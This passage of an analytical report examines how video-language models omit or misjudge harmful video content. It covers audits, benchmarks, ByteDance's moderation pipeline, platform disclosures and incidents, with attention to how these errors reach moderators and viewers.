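The general-purpose models in CapBench all date from 2025, and newer ones probably leave out less. On DREAM-1K, Gao and colleagues report a recall of 39.3 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 50.8 percent for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, compared with 34.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest progress has been uneven. *OmniCapBench* (2026), another test on ordinary videos, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 77 percent of the people and things in the test's references. That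 was more than Gemini 2.5 Pro identified, but the newer model's precision was slightly lower.

None of these newer results involves harmful videos, and better coverage of ordinary events might not mean better coverage of harmful ones. A developer could improve a model's visual perception and tighten its rules about explicit language in the same release. Violation recall would then depend on which change had the larger effect. No published test appears to have measured violation recall for a general-purpose model released in 2026.

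## Judgements of real harmful videos when the model is asked

Platforms and researchers who use video-language models to find harmful videos usually ask the model whether a video is harmful instead of asking it to describe the video. In tests on real videos, models asked this way missed from 5 percent to more than 95 percent of the harmful material. Much of this variation seems to depend on how clearly the question defines harm and whether the harm is visible or has to be inferred.

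### The TikTok audit

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri used Gemini to estimate how much harmful material TikTok shows people of different ages. They registered accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and used a script to scroll through the feeds. In a second round, the accounts also searched for 21 terms in the local language, such as the words for blood, nudity and casino. They collected 36,971 different videos across the two rounds.

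To choose a model, the researchers drew 25 videos at random for each country and age, for a total of 300. Two native speakers per country labelled each video under 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines, then settled their disagreements together. They had initially agreed on 80 percent of the videos, so some of the models' errors are on videos that people also labelled differently. The final labels included 102 harmful videos. Dangerous stunts were the largest group in France, and nudity and sexually suggestive material made up about two thirds of the harmful videos in Italy and Sweden. The results are therefore weaker evidence about violence and crime.

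Every model received definitions of all 13 categories. The text input was the caption and an audio transcript, and the frame input added eight evenly spaced frames to that text. The native video input was the video file without the caption. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision.

| Model | Input | Precision | Recall | Recall/precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Native video | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
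| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Frames and text | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Frames and text | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Frames and text | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Text | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Native video | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and text | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
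| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Even the set-up with the highest recall missed 42 percent of the harmful videos. Without pictures, the models missed between 66 and 88 percent. Giving GPT-4o-mini eight frames more than tripled its recall, but Qwen still missed about three quarters of the harmful videos, whether it received frames or the whole file.

The text also contained more information than the models used. Saffari and Pierri trained a small text classifier on part of the reference set, and it found 49 percent of the harmful videos from the text alone, although 57 percent of the videos it flagged were not harmful. The models' low recall on text may therefore be due partly to a bias against answering "harmful", as well as to evidence missing from the text.

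With frames and text, Gemini found 52 harmful videos, missed 48 and raised 24 false alarms. Saffari and Pierri suggest that this caution fits a tendency of Gemini's safety filter to refuse sensitive material. But they left blocked videos out of the comparison, so refusals can't explain any of the 48 misses. Counting blocked videos as misses would make a small difference. Gemini's service blocked six of the 300 native videos, and if all six were harmful, recall on native video would fall from 58 to about 55 percent.

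In the larger sample, the filter blocked about 1.1 percent of roughly 5,300 videos, and nearly 5 percent of the videos found by searching for nudity terms. Saffari and Pierri excluded these videos too, but also recalculated the results, counting every blocked or unreadable answer first as harmful and then as harmless. The national estimates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Even when Gemini correctly judged a video harmful, it sometimes gave the wrong reason. For 24 of the 52 harmful videos it found, its category matched neither the annotators' main category nor their second choice. It mostly confused similar categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content.

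### Estimating how common harm is

An auditor may only need to know what share of a feed is harmful. If a model correctly flags TP harmful videos, the total number it flags is TP/precision, and the total number of harmful videos is TP/recall. Dividing the first by the second gives

videos flagged / videos that are harmful = recall / precision

For every 100 harmful videos in the reference set, Gemini with native video flagged about 98 videos in total. Of these, 58 were harmful and 40 were not, so its false alarms nearly offset the 42 harmful videos it missed. Mistral with frames was less accurate but came equally close to the true total, flagging 102 videos, of which 44 were harmful and 58 were not. Either model would have given a good estimate of how many videos were harmful, but its flags would have been a poor guide to which ones to remove. Qwen with native video flagged only 40, so a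 feed in which 34 percent of the videos were harmful would have appeared to contain about 14 percent.

Saffari and Pierri based their main results on Gemini with frames, which agreed better with the annotators overall and cost about half as much per video as native video. Gemini flagged 29.7 percent of 5,108 videos with frames and 33.6 percent with native video. They say they can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. On the reference set, the errors with native video came closer to cancelling out, which suggests that it gives the better estimate of the overall share.

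However, the cancellation depends on how common harm is. If π is the harmful share of the feed and F is the share of harmless videos that the model wrongly flags, then

recall / precision = recall + F · (1 − π) / π

Gemini with frames flagged 52 percent of the harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones, or 12.6 percent. At these rates, in a feed with the same share of harmful videos as the reference set, its count of harmful videos would be 76 percent of the true number. The count would be about right if 21 percent of the videos were harmful. If only 10 percent were harmful, the count would be 66 percent too high, because false alarms from the many harmless videos would outnumber the harmful videos it missed.

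This complicates the audit's comparison between countries. Saffari and Pierri checked it by multiplying the rates for each country by that country's precision/recall, which is 1.5 for France. The correction raised the figure for French 40-year-olds to about 49 percent, above Italy's. But a fixed multiplier assumes that harm is as common in every group as in the reference set. Solving the formula above for the harmful share avoids that assumption:

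π = (share flagged − F) / (recall − F)

For French 40-year-olds, this gives a harmful share of about 98 percent, which can't be right. The reference set had only about 20 harmful videos for France, too few to estimate error rates reliably. The error rates also seem to change between feeds. In three of the twelve groups, Gemini flagged only about 7 percent of the videos shown before the search, well below its false-alarm rate on the reference set.

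The absolute percentages and small differences between groups are therefore uncertain, but large differences are more reliable. For accounts of Italian 19-year-olds, the flagged share was 7 percent while scrolling and 50 percent in the search results, a difference that classification errors alone could hardly produce.

### Comparison with professional reviewers

Advertisers pay for brand-safety checks to keep their adverts away from certain kinds of video. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers at Zefr, a brand-safety company. The comparison used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 for each of three topics.

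In the category for death, injury and military conflict, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 5 percent of the relevant videos and human reviewers missed 4 percent, while Llama 3.2 missed 24 percent and GPT-4o missed 36 percent. However, 14 percent of Gemini's flags were wrong, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4o's and 2 percent of the reviewers'.

GPT-4o had difficulty only with death and injury. It missed just 8 percent of the videos in each of the other two categories, one covering alcohol, tobacco and drugs and the other covering children's content. Adding pictures to the text didn't improve its results on death and injury, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 0.77 to 0.76. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 0.79 to 0.91.

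Levi and colleagues suggest that Gemini may understand video better because it processes the file directly. GPT-4o received frames chosen at shot changes, which might have missed an injury in the middle of a long shot. The scores are also consistent with GPT-4o having received the evidence and still answered no.

These recall figures are much higher than those in the TikTok audit, partly because the task was easier. The researchers asked a separate question for each rule, such as whether the video features alcohol, and counted the video as risky if any answer was yes. A model can answer that question without deciding whether the alcohol breaks a rule. In 89 percent of the risky videos, the evidence also appeared in more than one form, such as both the picture and the transcript. The researchers had also removed extremely graphic material, so the test gives little evidence about the worst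 videos.

The human scores may be too high. A senior member of the team measured them by checking a sample of the reviewers' finished work, and someone who can see the original answer is more likely to accept it than someone who judges the video afresh. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and even for that period, the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o on the same videos is too large to generalise about how well models recognised injury.

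### Surveillance footage

Security footage has no caption or title, and often no sound, to help the model interpret it. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, cut footage from two public datasets into clips of one to three seconds and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether each contained abnormal behaviour. They tried 13 versions of the question, first without naming any behaviours and then with the dataset's own list, such as fighting and theft.

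Without the list, the model found at most 18 percent of the abnormal clips in either dataset, whichever version of the question was used, but its flags were nearly always right. With one version, it found 4.5 percent of the abnormal three-second clips in the ShanghaiTech dataset and raised no false alarms. With the list added, it found 53 percent, and 81 percent of its flags were correct. On the second dataset, CHAD, the best result with a list was 34 percent.

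Yao and colleagues conclude that the model's main problem is a lack of "intent" rather than sight. The large gains from the same footage partly support this, because the model must have received enough evidence to classify many of the clips it had missed. But they also note that running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. The list supplied what the dataset's creators regarded as abnormal, which the model couldn't have known from the footage.

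Even in the best case, the model still missed about half of the abnormal clips, and the list does not explain why. Some clips probably showed too little to recognise. A clip counted as abnormal if even one of its frames did, so it might have included only the start of a fight. If the researchers left Gemini at its default of one frame per second, it also received only about three frames from a three-second clip. The wording of the question mattered too. With one long version, adding the list raised recall only from 3 to 9 percent.

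Two other public datasets, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, concentrate on more serious events. According to *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026), the UCF-Crime test set has 290 videos in 13 categories of crime, and the XD-Violence test set has 800 videos in six categories of violence. A detection system in *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026), built on a multimodal language model, scored 82 percent on UCF-Crime and 91 percent on XD-Violence without training on surveillance datasets. Its developers attribute the lower score on UCF-Crime to the low resolution of the videos, which would mean that the system failed to see the events.

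High scores like these don't necessarily mean that a model would report the crimes. Yao and colleagues point out that studies in this field often measure whether abnormal moments receive higher scores than normal ones. A model could score a robbery above an empty corridor and still answer no when asked about either.

### Harm that depends on meaning

*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's perception of harmful videos separately from its understanding of them. It has 1,379 videos, with violence and abuse the largest group at 24 percent, and three multiple-choice questions about each, 4,137 in total. The first question is about visible or audible evidence, such as an assault. The second is about what the clip conveys, for instance that the narrator is mocking the victim. The third requires knowledge from outside the clip, such as the meaning of a gesture in a particular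 community.

In the test, each of 19 models received 12 frames and a transcript. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and for people.

| | Visible or audible evidence | Meaning within the clip | Outside context |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 |
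| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 |

Every model scored lowest on the outside-context questions. These questions also had more complex wrong answer choices, which could explain some of the drop but probably not most of it, because people's scores hardly fell. However, the four people tested already knew the benchmark's rules, so an ordinary viewer might do less well.

The results for visible evidence are encouraging, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could still omit more than 4 percent of such events from its answers. A multiple-choice question implies that there is something to find, and one of the options describes it. The model can choose "a man stabs another man" from four options just by finding it more plausible than the others, but to report it in a summary, the model has to notice the stabbing and decide to mention it. The benchmark also has no harmless videos, so assuming that every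 clip contains harm doesn't lower a model's score.

Guessing raises the scores further. If a model correctly answers a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, its score will be k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered about 95 percent of the questions on evidence and 54 percent of those on outside context without guessing. The true figures could be lower if it ruled out some wrong options without understanding the video.

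*Distributed Implicit Harm* focuses on videos whose parts are harmless individually but harmful in combination. For example, a video might cut from a crowd of migrants to a swarm of rats. In other cases, the harm comes from combining harmless visuals with a harmless soundtrack.

Such videos are difficult to find by searching, so the researchers used language models to plan 9,725 harmful and harmless videos and video generators to produce them. They also collected 178 harmful and 122 harmless videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Twenty people checked a sample of both sets. They judged 94 to 98 percent of the harmful videos harmful when they watched them whole, but only 3 to 6 percent when they saw the parts separately.

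The table gives the percentage of harmful videos that models missed, with and without a list of harm categories in the prompt.

| How the harm arises | Model | Synthetic, no list | Synthetic, with list | Real, no list | Real, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a sequence of scenes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 56 | 67 | 65 |
| From a sequence of scenes | GPT-5.4 | 89 | 86 | 88 | 81 |
| From picture and sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 64 | 82 | 64 |
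| From picture and sound | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 87 | 78 | 76 | 70 |

The list helped Gemini much less with real sequences of scenes than with synthetic ones. With the list, Gemini found 45 of the 128 real videos instead of 42, so the large improvement on synthetic videos may not carry over to a platform. The list did help with real combinations of picture and sound, but that set had only 50 harmful videos.

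These miss rates use a stricter standard than the others, because an answer counted as correct only if another model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted both the verdict and the explanation. A model that called the migrant video harmful for the wrong reason would count as missing it. The models rarely raised false alarms, and most judged at least 97 percent of the harmless videos correctly.

Listing more of the visible events would fix a caption that leaves out a stabbing, but it wouldn't help with this kind of harm, because a caption could describe the crowd and the rats accurately and still give no hint of the insult.

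### Failing to see and failing to judge

If a model misses harm because it sees too little of a video, more frames or higher resolution should improve its accuracy. *Distributed Implicit Harm* varied the number of frames from 2 to 64 for three models. Accuracy rose sharply up to 8 frames and changed by at most 1.7 percentage points after that. Raising the resolution above 480 lines made no measurable difference. The models also often judged the separate parts correctly, so in most of these misses they failed to connect what they had received.

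Training on examples with explanations raised detection by more than 60 points for the strongest models tested, without increasing false alarms on harmless videos. It also raised detection sharply on the real videos, so the models had learned more than the style of the synthetic ones. The frames must have contained enough information to detect the harm, but the models had not used it before this training.

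HarmVideoBench supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues classified 200 errors made by two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that they had adapted to the benchmark. Only 15 to 19 percent were failures to notice evidence, while missing context and unsupported claims about harm were more common in both versions. But training had already improved these versions. The original model got 27 percent of the questions on visible evidence wrong. Simple training reduced that to 6.5 percent with the same number of frames, so many of the original errors weren't caused by missing frames.

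Graphic material in the TikTok audit may be an exception. Gemini classified 145 videos as shocking or graphic from at least one of two inputs, the native video or eight frames with the text. It flagged 47 only from the native video and 19 only from the frames and text. Saffari and Pierri describe the extra flags as over-flagging, but no annotator checked those videos. Eight frames from a one-minute video have a 27 percent chance of including a two-second shot of an injury, so some of the extra flags could be correct detections of harm that the frames missed.

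The balance also varies by category. Without a list of categories, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 51 percent of the synthetic sequences that implied dangerous activities, 64 percent for illegal activities, 80 percent for violence and 96 percent for sexual content. With the list, the figures for violence and sexual content fell to 53 and 56 percent, so many of those misses were probably failures to judge. General-purpose models also did worst on sexual material in CapBench, which tested captions.

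Asking for a description as well as a verdict would help a platform decide what to fix. If the description mentions the knife but the verdict is still "not harmful", the platform should change the rules in the prompt or train the model on such cases. If the description mentions only the guitarist, the platform should try again with more frames from the same few seconds. If the knife then appears, sparse sampling was probably the cause. If it doesn't, the model may have failed to recognise the knife or left it out of the description, and the answer alone won't show which.

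## Where omissions do damage: platforms, moderators and viewers

A caption that leaves out a stabbing does damage only when a person or another program relies on it. ByteDance's moderation system uses the caption to help decide whether a video gets a closer check. People may also use a summary to decide whether to watch a video, and blind viewers may have little other information about what it shows.

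### How an omission passes through ByteDance's system

Yang and colleagues describe two main checks. The first, the risk filter, covers every video on the platform. It combines UNIVID's caption with the on-screen text, the title and signals from small models that each specialise in one policy. It then scores the video against each policy and passes it on if any score exceeds the threshold. The second check, a smaller model called UNIVID-Lite, either approves the video or identifies the rule it breaks.

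Suppose someone uploads the street clip with the title "Saturday in town", and UNIVID's caption mentions only the shoppers, the bus and the guitarist. The on-screen text is a few shop names. Unless one of the small models detects the stabbing, the clip will probably score low on every policy and never reach UNIVID-Lite.

UNIVID-Lite might have caught the stabbing, because it works from the video frames instead of the first caption. It also receives a transcript of the speech, which might include someone shouting about a knife. But Yang and colleagues don't list speech among the filter's inputs, so the transcript may help only after the clip has passed the filter.

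Another model, UNIVID-RAG, is meant to catch violations that UNIVID-Lite misses. It receives the same kinds of input, plus three similar cases that the system retrieves from a store of about 100,000 past violations by comparing captions. A caption that mentions only shoppers and a guitarist would probably retrieve the wrong cases, so an omission can weaken this check too, although the model still receives the frames.

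In a simulated test, the filter found 78.2 percent of violating videos at a threshold where 65 percent of its flags were correct. Later checks can't raise overall recall above 78.2 percent at that threshold, because they never receive the violations the filter missed. If UNIVID-Lite caught nine out of ten of the violations that reached it, the two checks together would catch about 70 percent. With a lower threshold, the filter would pass on more violations, but also more harmless videos.

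In the same test, the filter still found 72.3 percent of violating videos without UNIVID, which gives an idea of how well the other signals make up for a missing caption. UNIVID made a bigger difference for violations that had previously escaped detection, raising recall from 33.3 to 59.8 percent. A misleading caption could be worse than none, because a filter trained with captions may give a lower score to a clip whose caption describes only shoppers.

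### What the leakage figures mean

Yang and colleagues also simulated the whole system. "View-weighted violation leakage" fell from 0.255 percent under the old system to 0.146 percent under the new one. They don't explain the calculation, but the term probably means the share of all views that go to violating videos the system missed. If so, such videos would get 1.46 million of every billion views, down from 2.55 million.

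Weighting by views makes sense for measuring exposure, because one missed video with a million views reaches as many people as a thousand missed videos with a thousand views each. But it counts a view of a stabbing the same as a view of three men on a motorcycle. The rate also doesn't show what share of the harm remained after moderation. If violating videos would have attracted 1 percent of views without moderation, a leakage of 0.146 percent means that about 15 percent of that exposure remained, but if they would have attracted 0.3 percent, nearly half remained.

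Stricter platform rules can also raise such a rate, even if people watch the same videos as before. YouTube reports that a similar measure, its Violative View Rate, rose slightly in 2025 because of stricter rules on online gambling.

It isn't possible to tell how much of UNIVID's remaining leakage comes from omissions in captions, because a violating video can also get through if the threshold is too high or UNIVID-Lite approves it. The new system replaced more than 1,000 specialised models, so the improvement can't be credited to captions alone either.

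Wrongful flags, which Yang and colleagues call "overkill", fell from 35.4 to 22.3 percent. They don't define the term, but it probably means the share of flags that were wrong. In a separate test, the decision stage with UNIVID-RAG had a precision of 78.3 percent, so 21.7 percent of its flags were wrong, which is close to the overkill figure.

All these figures come from ByteDance, and most are from simulations. Yang and colleagues report one result from live traffic. After they added UNIVID to the risk filter, the system found 11.5 percent more violations, and its precision rose from 35.9 to 75.6 percent. Outside researchers cannot check this result.

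Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss a violation that appears in only one frame. They don't report how many frames it samples, so the coverage formula can't be used to estimate how often a 4-second stabbing would go unseen.

### What other platforms disclose

Meta and TikTok are also handing more moderation to AI, but they disclose less about how their systems work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It considers AI well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, but people will keep a key role in decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts.

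Meta's announcement doesn't mention language models or video moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are based on large language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times article, language models now handle about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta plans to raise this to more than 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. It had been using Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Neither article specifies how much of this work involves video.

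Meta claims that its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests and that nobody has verified them independently. The figures don't include the omission rate, which depends on how many violations the reviewers find: if they find 80 of every 100, the systems find 88 and miss 12, but if they find 50, the systems find 55 and miss 45.

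TikTok was testing language models in moderation in 2025, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) reports that automated systems, which analyse pictures, sound and keywords together, removed 178 million of the 184 million videos that TikTok took down in the first quarter of 2026. That is 96.7 percent of the removed videos, but the figure doesn't measure how many violating videos stayed up.

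TikTok says its systems remove a video automatically only when they are highly confident that it breaks the rules, and that ambiguous cases go to human moderators. This does little to protect against omissions. If a system doesn't detect a stabbing in a street clip, it will treat the clip as harmless rather than ambiguous, and a moderator may never see it unless a user reports it.

TikTok is also reducing the number of people who could catch such mistakes. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the change as a move to "AI-first moderation". According to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*, TikTok made 400 moderators in London redundant in December 2025. It has since cut 300 trust-and-safety jobs in Ireland and announced it will lay off all 250 moderators in Nashville.

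### People who rely on a summary

Cao and colleagues call skimming a video while relying on the generated text a new way of watching, but they have no user study showing how common it is or how much people trust the text. The damage from omissions depends on how readers act on the text as well as on the omission rates the paper reports.

For example, a teacher who reads a summary saying that the street clip shows shoppers and a guitarist might play it to a class and expose children to a stabbing. An accurate summary would have helped the teacher avoid this. A journalist looking for footage of the attack might read the same summary and never open the clip. Someone who watched the whole clip anyway would get no warning but would still find out what happened.

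Blind and low-vision people often can't check a video's description against the picture. If the description omits a stabbing, they may hear a scream and realise that something is wrong, but if the clip is silent or has music over it, they may have no hint of the attack. Researchers know little about the consequences, according to two papers on AI descriptions for these users. *Describe Now* (2024) notes that the descriptions' effectiveness for them "remains largely unknown", and *VideoA11y* (2025) notes that the wider impact of inaccurate descriptions is "largely unexplored".

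*Describe Now* studies descriptions that users request on demand. These could help someone who hears a scream and asks what happened. But if the model's answer falsely rules out violence, the user may dismiss the scream. Users who hear nothing unusual also have no particular reason to ask.

Descriptions also have to be short. *VideoA11y* reports that blind and low-vision users generally prefer descriptions that fit into the video without pausing it, which may leave time for only a few words about each scene. A model that gives violence no more priority than a passing bus, as some captions in CapBench did, could easily leave out a stabbing.

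Listeners will differ in how much graphic detail they want. *VideoA11y* recommends more research into users' preferences on detail and tone, and warns that harmful content in the human annotations its method uses could affect users' well-being. A description could state plainly that one man stabs another and let the listener decide whether to hear more, but the listener doesn't get that choice if the model leaves the stabbing out.

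### Two incidents that come close

In September 2025, after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, Grok, the chatbot on X, called an authentic video of the shooting a "meme edit" and claimed that there was "No actual harm", according to NDTV. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that Grok repeated the claim when users objected.

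This resembles a wrong denial, but the reports don't establish that Grok processed any frames of the video. Grok may have relied on the text of the posts or on information from before the shooting. The AI Incident Database records that Perplexity's account on X also claimed, in a reply about a tweet, that Kirk was still alive, so a chatbot could make this mistake without misreading a video. Grok's answer mentioned the apparent shot and dismissed it as an effect, whereas an answer with a typical omission wouldn't mention the shot.

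*AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists confusion and conspiracy theories as the harm from the incident. However, the entry's summary is AI-generated, and the entry covers several chatbots and false claims, including the misidentification of suspects.

In the second incident, in August 2026, a livestream of a man harming himself stayed on TikTok for about 15 minutes. LBC reports that TikTok said its AI had flagged the stream within minutes, but that a human moderator got an error message when trying to remove it. If that is right, the failure came after the AI had detected the harm.

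A former TikTok moderator, Lynda Ouazar, then reported a repost of the stream and was told an hour later that it contained "no violations". That looks like a serious miss, but LBC doesn't establish whether a person or an AI system reviewed the repost or, if it was an AI system, what kind.

Neither incident is a confirmed case of harm caused by a video-language model's omission. Proving such a case would require the video, the model's answer, evidence that the model had processed the video, and someone who had relied on the answer. A person who trusts an incomplete summary may never discover the mistake, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that omissions are harmless.

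### The cost of reporting too much

A system that flags more videos will usually catch more harmful ones, but it will also flag more lawful ones. This trade-off can be steep. With UNIVID-RAG added, UNIVID-Lite caught 53.6 percent of previously missed violations, up from 51.1 percent, but its precision fell from 85.4 to 78.3 percent.

Yang and colleagues also report a "violation rate", which appears to be the share of videos that the system marks as violating. If so, the figures for one million videos would be as follows.

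| System | Videos flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVID-Lite | 13,400 | about 11,440 | about 1,960 |
| UNIVID-Lite with UNIVID-RAG | 14,800 | about 11,590 | about 3,210 |

UNIVID-RAG therefore adds about 150 correct flags and 1,250 wrong ones, or roughly eight wrong flags for each correct one. The ratio is approximate because the published rates are rounded. A platform might accept that ratio if people review the flags, but it would be hard to justify if the system removed every flagged video automatically.

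Moderators have described some of these mistakes. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*, which draws on reporting by The Independent, mentions AI systems that mistake hand gestures for guns and stains on a wall for blood. Ouazar told LBC that AI can't tell whether someone is holding a knife to cook or to commit a crime. Neither account identifies the systems as video-language models or shows how common the mistakes are.

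Meta employees have raised similar concerns with The Guardian, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that AI often removes posts that should stay up, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get such decisions corrected. Meta replied that its systems make fewer mistakes than people and that users can appeal.

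The available counts of wrongful removals are incomplete. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these cases don't prove that every decision was wrong or that AI was responsible. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 5 percent of those it had removed, but this figure may leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

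TikTok's EU report for late 2025 gives a more favourable figure. Later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That figure covers only decisions made without prior human review, so it isn't directly comparable with UNIVID's overkill rate.

News, medical and educational videos are especially at risk of wrongful removal because an accurate description of them can sound like a violation. A news report might show the same stabbing as a post that celebrates it, and a surgical training film shows a blade cutting into a body. Leaving these details out of captions might keep the videos online, but it would also hide the post that celebrates the stabbing. Captions should describe the stabbing or surgery along with its context, such as the reporter's commentary or the operating theatre,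 so that a moderator can tell the videos apart.
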